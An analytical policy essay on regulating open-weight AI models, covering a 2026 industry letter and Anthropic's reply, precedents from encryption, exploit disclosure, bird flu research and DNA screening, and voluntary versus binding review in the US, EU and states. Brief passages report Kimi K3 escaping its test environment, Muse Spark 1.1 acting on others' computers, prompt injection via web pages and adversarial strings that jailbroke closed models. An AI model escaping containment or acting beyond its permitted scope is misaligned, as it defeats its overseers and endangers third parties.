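The growth in ordinary use shows that open-weight models are good enough for a lot of work. It is weak evidence about *d*, because these customers still had access to closed models. Large companies also have engineers who can set up a new model, while many criminals do not.

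It is unclear whether misusers would switch more or less readily than businesses. If the open-weight model does work three times as often, better-informed misusers have probably switched already. Those still using the closed model may be the least able to switch, or may need its greater ability. But they could also learn from a widely reported shutdown that alternatives exist. In June they could switch without using an open-weight model, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available. People who switched to those models fit neither group in the simple condition and would need a separate success rate.

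Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and promoted it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this release and new models from Rio de Janeiro's city government and the Japanese company Sakana as deliberate responses to the shutdown. Z.AI's marketing may well have been a response, but a company cannot train a large model in a day. The date alone does not show that the shutdown caused the release, let alone that misusers moved to GLM-5.2.

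### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute among AI companies. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The letter argues that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition and protect customers from dependence on one supplier. It also warns that a few closed models create single points of failure. Customers around the world had just lost access to one such model, Fable 5, after a single company received a letter.

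The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that releasers cannot control modified copies. They oppose bans and "premature restrictions" and prefer testing and protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also argue that openness helps defenders.

Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort, sells chips to anyone who runs models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell hosted open-weight models, and Meta and Reflection publish their own. OpenAI and Google are less obvious supporters because they mainly sell closed models. However, OpenAI has also published open weights, and both companies do business with other signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

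A few days later, Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. In terms of the displacement condition, such a ban would move lawful customers back to closed models and leave misusers' options almost unchanged.

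Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Testers would look for dangerous hacking and biology abilities and for signs that a model might act against its users' intentions. They would also check whether open weights made the danger worse, instead of assuming an answer. Amodei acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree.

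Anthropic's commercial interest is as plain as the signatories'. It sells closed models at premium prices and was preparing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. It had also promised the government early access to its models after the June shutdown. Compulsory testing would put a similar burden on its cheaper open-weight competitors and could keep some of their models off the market. But Amodei rejected the ban on business use, even though the ban would have protected Anthropic from competition more directly.

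The letter and the reply disagree less than the dispute suggested. Both oppose a ban, and the letter does not mention compulsory testing, so a signatory could accept such testing for the most capable models or regard it as a premature restriction. If testing did stop developers from publishing dangerous open-weight models, people who misuse closed models would have fewer good alternatives, and restrictions on closed models would be less likely to backfire. Testing would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

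### The case for reviewing both

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University and declares no commercial interest, wants American reviews to cover open-weight models whether or not they come from the United States. MacCarthy's argument is mostly about ordinary use. A model can take unintended actions on other people's computers whether its weights are public or private, as the incident with Muse Spark 1.1 suggests. Security researchers say Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Most people who download a model don't want to make it dangerous, so a review would protect them if it found a fault and the developer fixed it before release.

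Opponents say that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. That comparison slightly understates the difference, because distilling a closed model takes far more work than stripping the refusals from a downloaded one. But the objection supports a different kind of review, in which reviewers remove the refusals themselves and test what is left, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did.

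MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review, and discounts the objection that nobody could enforce such a ban. In MacCarthy's view, reviewing Chinese models would give the United States leverage, because it could make compliance a condition of access to the American market. The exemption gives up that leverage before talks with China have begun. The amount of leverage depends on the developer. Moonshot sells hosted access and commercial licences, so it has American income to lose, but a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from American customers would have little reason to comply.

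## What do earlier releases of dual-use knowledge and tools show?

The United States tried to restrict strong encryption software, which people could copy for free and also get from abroad, and the dispute lasted most of the 1990s. Governments, companies and scientists have since had similar arguments about software flaws, a laboratory-made bird flu and made-to-order DNA.

### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation,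 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, so people abroad could buy the book and scan it.

Companies could export weaker products much more easily, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Using a longer key takes a defender almost no extra effort, but each extra bit doubles the search, so at the same speed a 128-bit key would take more than 10^23 years to find.

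The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government in 1995 because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the program's source code was protected speech and that the export licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which voided the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before the rehearing. An open-weight releaser could use Bernstein's argument, but the case set no binding precedent. The panel also relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, which nobody can do with a list of weights.

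US export controls on encryption left foreign customers with weak protection and cost American companies sales. They did little to stop criminals, because encryption was available from other countries. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US. After the US relaxed the controls in 2000, everyone who banks or shops online benefited. The burden shifted to police and intelligence agencies, which could read fewer messages, and to victims of the crimes they could not solve. Many secure websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use them.

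### Software flaws and attack tools

In the 1990s, software makers often ignored flaws that security researchers reported to them privately. Some researchers began to publish flaws in full to force repairs, which also revealed them to attackers. The compromise was the disclosure deadline, which gives the maker a fixed time to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. The CERT Coordination Center, which handles flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000, and from 2014 Google's Project Zero made 90 days the best-known standard. Before deadlines, customers bore the risk of flaws they didn't know about. Deadlines gave makers a reason to hurry, and the remaining risk fell mainly on customers who were slow to install the fix.

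Criminals have used both Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two security-testing tools that were released in different ways. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, has been free to download since 2003. Cobalt Strike, which imitates an intruder already inside a network, has been on sale since 2012, and its maker checks who is buying it. Ransomware gangs ran cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, so the leak of a restricted product harmed hospitals and other victims. But a cracked copy has to communicate with a server the attacker controls, and investigators can recognise those servers. In June 2024 an international police operation got 593 of them taken offline. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% over two years.

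Governments also tried export controls. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 countries coordinated their export rules, added systems for creating and running "intrusion software". The main target was companies selling spyware to repressive governments. When the United States published a draft of its own rule in May 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The United States shelved the draft, but the member countries did not exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks until December 2017, four years after they had adopted the control.

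### The bird flu papers

In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed cases.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but cannot give orders, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods, and that officials give the details only to scientists who needed them. Nobody had a workable way to choose those scientists or to keep the details from spreading further, and Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September. In January, flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days,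 but the pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both in full by the end of June.

While the work was unpublished, the main danger was a laboratory accident, which would have threatened staff and neighbours first. Publication added the danger that another skilled group might repeat the work, which put people all over the world at risk. It also helped the people who monitor wild flu by showing them which changes to look for. Nobody is known to have used the papers for an attack, but few people had the skill and equipment to try, so the absence of a known attack is weak evidence about whether the board's first advice was too cautious. The United States later moved the review earlier, to when a funding agency considers a project, because the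 virus already exists by the time a journal receives the paper.

### Synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York used DNA made this way to produce working poliovirus. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* showed how easy it was to order DNA from a dangerous virus by having a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome sent to a house in London under an invented company name. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what happened next. Suppliers formed associations and began to compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. In 2009 two of the largest firms proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check without the human experts that others used, but they withdrew it within months after critics said it would miss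 too much. The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, and compliance was voluntary.

Many suppliers complied. But screening an order costs money, and that cost has grown as a share of the price because DNA keeps getting cheaper. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) found that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders while smaller ones were inconsistent. A responsible supplier therefore paid for screening that a customer could avoid by ordering elsewhere. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money but let suppliers attest to their own compliance. In May 2025, nine days after the framework's first rules were due to take effect, an executive order called for a replacement.

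The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, it requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check customers' identity, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and report suspicious ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

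Screening is still voluntary for much of the market:

- **Private buyers.** The American policy doesn't cover companies, individuals or laboratories without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts the share of American research on human pathogens without such funding at about 25%.
- **Other countries.** Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Union is considering a compulsory system with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins do not expect its adoption before 2027. In most places the main legal check is export control, and *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that this penalises suppliers only for shipping dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.
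- **Existing machines.** Benchtop synthesisers print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. New ones sold under the policy must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves the many machines already in use alone, as 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports from an article in *Science*. Makers may offer to buy them back but don't have to.

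Even the compulsory part has weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that someone could try to stay below the length limit by splitting an order among suppliers. NIST has also received a lot of work without enough money to do it, according to 王.

Unusually, much of the DNA supply industry wants a law requiring screening. NTI reports that major American DNA suppliers have endorsed bills covering the whole market, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a June appeal for compulsory screening from scientists, technologists and former officials. A law would make the suppliers' less careful competitors pay for screening too, and it might also favour large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily.

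### The cases side by side

| Release | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone see the users? | Is there a physical bottleneck? | How fast can defenders respond? | Extra work for a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | No | Rarely, though the encrypted traffic is visible | No | At once, by using it themselves; police must find other evidence | Very little: install a program |
| Software flaws and attack tools | No, but a repair makes a known flaw useless | Partly, because attacks leave traces on networks | No | Days to months, longer for neglected machines | Little with a ready-made tool |
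| Bird flu papers | No | No | Yes: a laboratory, materials and skilled hands | Months to years for a vaccine | A great deal |
| Synthetic DNA | A supplier can refuse an order but not recall a delivery | Yes, if the supplier checks | Yes: the DNA itself | Before delivery if screening works; months to years after an outbreak | A great deal after the DNA arrives |
| Open-weight models | No | Only hosts can, and only their own customers | Weak: processors, for the largest models | Depends on the target | Little to remove refusals; the rest depends on the task |

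On the first two questions, open-weight models are among the hardest of the five to control. The answers to the last two depend on what the model is used to attack, because defenders can repair software within weeks but may need a year to make a vaccine.

### When publishing helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to judge such cases before the outcome is known. Publication matters less to either attackers or defenders if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they can't understand and apply it. Whether defenders can turn the knowledge into protection also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it.

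A hypothetical software flaw shows how these factors interact. Suppose a few criminals already know about the flaw and do $1 million of damage a month, and the product will stay in use for two more years. If no one else learns of the flaw, the damage totals $24 million. Immediate publication brings in more criminals and triples the damage to $3 million a month, but the maker writes a fix in three months and owners take two more to install it, so the total is $15 million. With a 90-day deadline before publication, the maker writes the fix while the flaw is still private. The damage is then $1 million a month for those three months and $3 million a month for the two months of installation, for a total of $9 million.

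Disclosure works only if owners install the fix fairly quickly. If they took more than seven months, even disclosure with a deadline would do more damage than silence. Physical locks, which Shevlane and Dafoe also use as a comparison, take longer to fix than software because a locksmith has to replace each one. Silence also looks better if no criminal knows the secret yet, as with the bird flu papers, because nobody could already have been attacking people with a virus that had only just been created.

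Shevlane and Dafoe warn against carrying the habits of computer security over to AI research. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) apply the same factors to model weights and expect publication to favour attackers more as models improve. They call this conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence varies by use and better defences could change it.

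### Why a patch works for software

People at risk from a software flaw want to fix it, and once they have repaired their own copies, an attacker can't use the flaw against them. This doesn't work for a dangerous ability in a published model, because the copy that needs repair belongs to the attacker, who has no reason to repair it.

Software is also easier to fix than an AI model. An engineer can usually trace a flaw to a few lines of code, change them, test the result and send it to millions of machines through automatic updates. Nobody can identify the few weights among hundreds of billions that make a model helpful to a hacker, so developers retrain the model and test whether its behaviour has improved. The improvement is often only partial. A company that has fine-tuned the old version must then repeat its training and checks on the new one, whereas a repaired software library can often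 directly replace the old one.

Even users who mean no harm may have a reason not to install a model's safety updates. A software update normally protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Seger and colleagues give the example of an artist who uses an image generator to make nudes and would lose that ability by updating.

This contrast applies to abilities that can be used to hurt other people. Some flaws instead hurt the model's own user, as when instructions hidden on a web page hijack a model reading it for someone. Users want these flaws fixed, so in such cases an open-weight model is much more like ordinary software, though a complete fix may not exist.

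Software patches don't reach everyone. Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used it to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Seger and colleagues cite research showing that developers who build on open-source software more often than not fail to install updates, even when the licence requires them to. But the hospitals could have protected themselves by installing a free update, whereas they couldn't patch a model on an attacker's computer.

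### Did openness make software safer?

The open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 compares open weights with open-source software. According to the letter, open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

The history of software supports a weaker version of this. Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In March 2024 an engineer named Andres Freund noticed that some logins were taking half a second too long, examined the open-source code responsible, and found a back door that someone had spent about two years preparing. Few people outside a company could have done that with its closed product. But openness had also let the intruder join the project as a volunteer. Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed passwords and keys on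 a large share of the web's secure servers, sat in open code for two years until 2014. The flaw that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD had been there for 27 years.

Programmers can read source code and see what it will do. They can learn less from open weights, because they can only probe the model from outside or study its internal activity, which researchers still understand poorly. Wide access still helps people discover odd behaviour that the developer never thought to test for, and Seger and colleagues consider it more useful for this than for catching simple bugs. These discoveries can also help attackers. In 2023 researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

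The letter also says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This argument is strong for hacking, because defenders with a good model can find and fix flaws in their own code before anyone attacks. Project Glasswing achieved some of this with a closed model, but only for chosen organisations.

Replying for Anthropic, Dario Amodei rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and gives biology as the counterexample. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. The letter he is replying to doesn't address this risk, since the only attackers it discusses are hackers.

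The evidence supports Amodei's claim about defenders. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Publishing a model may help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but it does not shorten clinical trials or build factories.

The claim about attackers is less certain. According to Epstein and colleagues, some biologists have long argued that making a pathogen takes practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from written instructions. AISI found that models helped non-experts write workable instructions for recovering a virus, which is evidence that this barrier is weakening, but the participants did not have to carry them out. Policy can also change which materials are "widely available". If every supplier screened orders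 properly, a would-be attacker would have a harder time getting the DNA, though Gronvall cautions that there are many ways to alter DNA without ordering a whole sequence.

Amodei wants tests before release to settle the matter. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population, so even a thorough test would answer only half the question. The comparison with open-source software is reasonable for hacking if defenders keep up with repairs. It is a poor guide for biology, because nothing in the history of software resembles a vaccine that takes a year to develop and has to be given to each person separately.

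### Which lessons carry over

Encryption controls failed largely because foreigners could supply encryption too. An American restriction on open weights has the same problem, since many of the best open-weight models come from China. But only a few developers can afford to train a leading model, whereas a few good programmers could write an encryption program, so a restriction that bound all of those developers could last longer than the encryption controls did. The good outcome of releasing encryption is a weaker guide to open weights, because it came mainly from mathematics that favours whoever is protecting a message. No comparable result protects hospitals from hackers or people from viruses.

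The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 repeated the problem with the Wassenaar rules by also cutting off people who were repairing software. Controls on AI models could avoid some of this by exempting defensive work from the start, rather than adding the exemption later, as the Wassenaar countries did.

The most useful lesson from the bird flu papers is that decisions about dangerous work should be made before the work is done. The advisory board had only bad options because it had to decide after the virus existed and one of its creators had described it in public. A developer can avoid this by deciding before training what a model should be able to do, as Moonshot partly did with the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The board's attempt to share the methods only with suitable scientists is also a warning for anyone who plans to give weights to vetted users without first working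 out who qualifies and how to prevent leaks.

The Cobalt Strike case shows that police can still limit misuse of a leaked tool if using it exposes people to detection. They could apply the same method to criminals who rent servers to run an open-weight model for an attack, because the attack still crosses a network. They could not use that method to find someone who plans an attack with a model at home.

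DNA screening differs from all of these because a supplier can check every order, much as the developer of a closed model can refuse any request. A benchtop synthesiser is closer to an open-weight model, and regulators have dealt with new machines by requiring approval before they print. That is much harder with a file of weights, because its owner can run it on ordinary processors with software that has no approval step. Market pressure on open-weight releasers is also weaker, because they need users to download only once, while DNA suppliers need repeat customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and that a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want those customers.

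Screening orders for biological materials can make up for some of the control a developer loses by publishing model weights, and it works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. Hacking has no equivalent safeguard because attackers don't need physical materials that a supplier could refuse to ship.

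## Where can voluntary review stand in for regulation?

Voluntary review of AI models performs some of the functions of regulation, but it has a weakness similar to that of voluntary DNA screening. For years, careful DNA suppliers paid to screen orders that customers could place elsewhere. Regulation has at least six functions: covering every relevant developer, obtaining information, setting a common standard, stopping a dangerous release, informing the public, and continuing when a company's incentives change.

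| Function | Closed developers | Open-weight releasers |
|---|---|---|
| Covering every relevant developer | Leading American companies mostly take part, but any of them can skip a model | The American framework exempts at least some, and foreign ones have little reason to join |
| Obtaining information | Good while companies cooperate | Good after publication, when anyone can test the model; before that, only if the releaser cooperates |
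| Setting a common standard | Weak: companies write their own policies, and the American benchmark is classified | Weak, and few releasers follow recommended testing practices |
| Stopping a release | Only if the company agrees or fears something worse | The same, and only before publication |
| Informing the public | Depends on what companies and officials choose to publish | Somewhat better, because outsiders can examine the weights |
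| Lasting when incentives change | Weak | Weak, and nobody can undo a single lapse |

Voluntary review is best at obtaining information. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access gives agencies time to test a model for both offensive and defensive hacking uses. Companies that take part can expect questions about the model's architecture, its training data and their own test results. In return, they get expert testing they might not be able to do themselves. But agencies see only what companies choose to share. Major developers could decline, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, or a review could be too short to find the risks. Even a willing company can skip a review, as Anthropic did with AISI in September.

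AISI could test GLM-5.2 in July without Z.AI's permission because anyone could download the model. The results were useful to defenders, but by then no finding could have kept the model off the internet. Even before a release, a voluntary reviewer has no power to stop it. This matters most for open weights, because a mistake there is hardest to correct.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test models before release, protect unreleased weights and report on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed it had kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.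 The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers.

Companies did worst on protecting weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company with excellent defences might sensibly say little about them. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. The promise also suited some signatories poorly, since several hardly develop models. Still, a regulator could inspect a company's defences in private and confirm that they exist, whereas the public has to trust the company to keep an unverified promise. The scores also don't show how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because some of them would have tested their models anyway.

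At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including some that had made the earlier promises, agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks. Four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve of the twenty have done so. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

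*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry. The scores also cover only written policies, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests. But most companies could do much better using existing practices, since a company that adopted the best one on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

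None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and seven gave internal auditors no role. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, so nobody can tell whether a company that carries on has broken its word.

The most recent scores come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger regulation. Its expert panel graded nine companies, and none scored above a C+. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (eWEEK, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). On risk assessment, three companies earned a C+ and four failed. On existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole, no company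 scored above a D+ and six failed.

DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights, and Mistral objected that the index penalises open releases. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build in whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is fair for any grade on monitoring users, which a releaser can't do, but it is a poor answer to a low grade for assessing risks before release, the only time a releaser has as much control as anyone else.

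Companies also tend to weaken their promises when they become hard to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had made their commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Axios notes that companies that once broadly prohibited military work now pursue it. Some of these changes may be reasonable. Legislatures weaken laws too, but they normally have to do so in public and by a vote.

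### Is the American framework voluntary?

Events in June set the American framework for reviewing closed models apart from these earlier promises. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. The Center for American Progress concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

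The Center opposes this administration, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the administration having bad motives. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but neither possibility changes the threat to other companies.

Companies also have some grounds for suspecting the government's motives. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism, without a credible threat to national security, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's measure, not the June export order. It also came about six months after the dispute began, and a new model can be outdated by then.

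The threat of export controls lets the American framework stop a release, which voluntary review normally cannot do, but it does not provide a common standard. The AI policy publication Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, objected that the June decision followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger, and called the result "the worst version" of licensing. By the end of June, some in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

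An American agency that wants to bind companies normally has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain its final decision, and companies can challenge the rule in court. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass this process. A company that has formally agreed to everything has nothing to challenge. It could sue over an export order, but its customers would already have lost access by then.

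The secrecy of the framework makes this harder to judge. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, sued the Commerce and Treasury departments, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The group had made a freedom of information request in August (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the government's legal basis for the reviews. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would apply while the case continues. The suit doesn't challenge the reviews themselves, so a win would inform the public but wouldn't change who decides. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding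 the information in early November.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass, and an attacker could learn what the government considers dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on which models qualify, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly names one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but secret rules would make it hard for outsiders to rule out.

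### The case for keeping it voluntary

Voluntary review can start quickly. The White House finished its framework about two months after the president signed the order, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026. In that time, models went from struggling to hold a conversation to breaking into company networks, so detailed tests written into law in 2021 would have been the wrong ones.

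Voluntary review can also draw on expertise that few regulators have. The NSA knows how governments attack networks and can test a model against methods it would never disclose in a public rule. A voluntary scheme lets companies share unfinished work without worrying that every weakness they reveal will lead to a fine. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the White House promises, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and work across countries with different legal systems. The burden is also lighter, particularly for small developers that could not afford a compliance department.

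But most of these advantages come from having experts test the model, so a compulsory review could keep them. Congress could require the same 30 days of access for the same classified tests. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) takes roughly this view in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that the order lays the groundwork for a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. Candour and flexibility would be harder to keep, because a company facing penalties may tell reviewers only what the law requires, and a threshold written into a statute can be out of date within a year.

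Voluntary review is most useful for learning what a good test looks like before a legislature requires one. It also works reasonably well for a closed developer that wants to sell to the government and has a reputation to protect. It works much less well for a company with neither incentive, and a single such company can release weights that anyone can download.

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of its training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on its model.

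Providers of models with systemic risk have more duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will exceed that threshold. The Act also covers foreign developers, who must provide this information whether or not they want to cooperate.

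Free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation requirements, but not from those for a copyright policy and a summary of training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has such a condition, so the model probably doesn't qualify.

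The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so on paper, developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as developers of the most capable closed ones. This is the opposite of the American approach.

Companies can show that they comply with their mandatory duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code recognises that open weights are hard to monitor after release. It encourages releasers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models. Mistral reportedly committed to the code, while Meta publicly refused to sign it.

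The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it does not approve models before release, so an order against an open-weight releaser would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires companies to publish their safety policies and follow them. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, the subject on which companies had publicly disclosed the least. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state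 about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same report as launching a hosted service. Releasers will have a harder time reporting incidents because they may never hear about them.

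Under SB 53, a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law makes voluntary promises more durable because a company can no longer quietly ignore them, but the company still decides what to promise. If its policy says only that it "may consider" a pause, not pausing doesn't violate the policy. The law could encourage vaguer policies, since a precise commitment is easier to break.

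New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar in most respects. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with the governor removed that ban. The ban would have mattered most for open weights because it applied before release.

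Neither state can therefore stop a release under these laws, and both laws rely on measures of size that fit open-weight releasers badly. A company that gives its models away may have little revenue even if its models are dangerous. A developer can stay below a computing-power threshold by training more efficiently. The federal government may also try to override the state laws, and the Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI rules.

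### Three proposals in Congress

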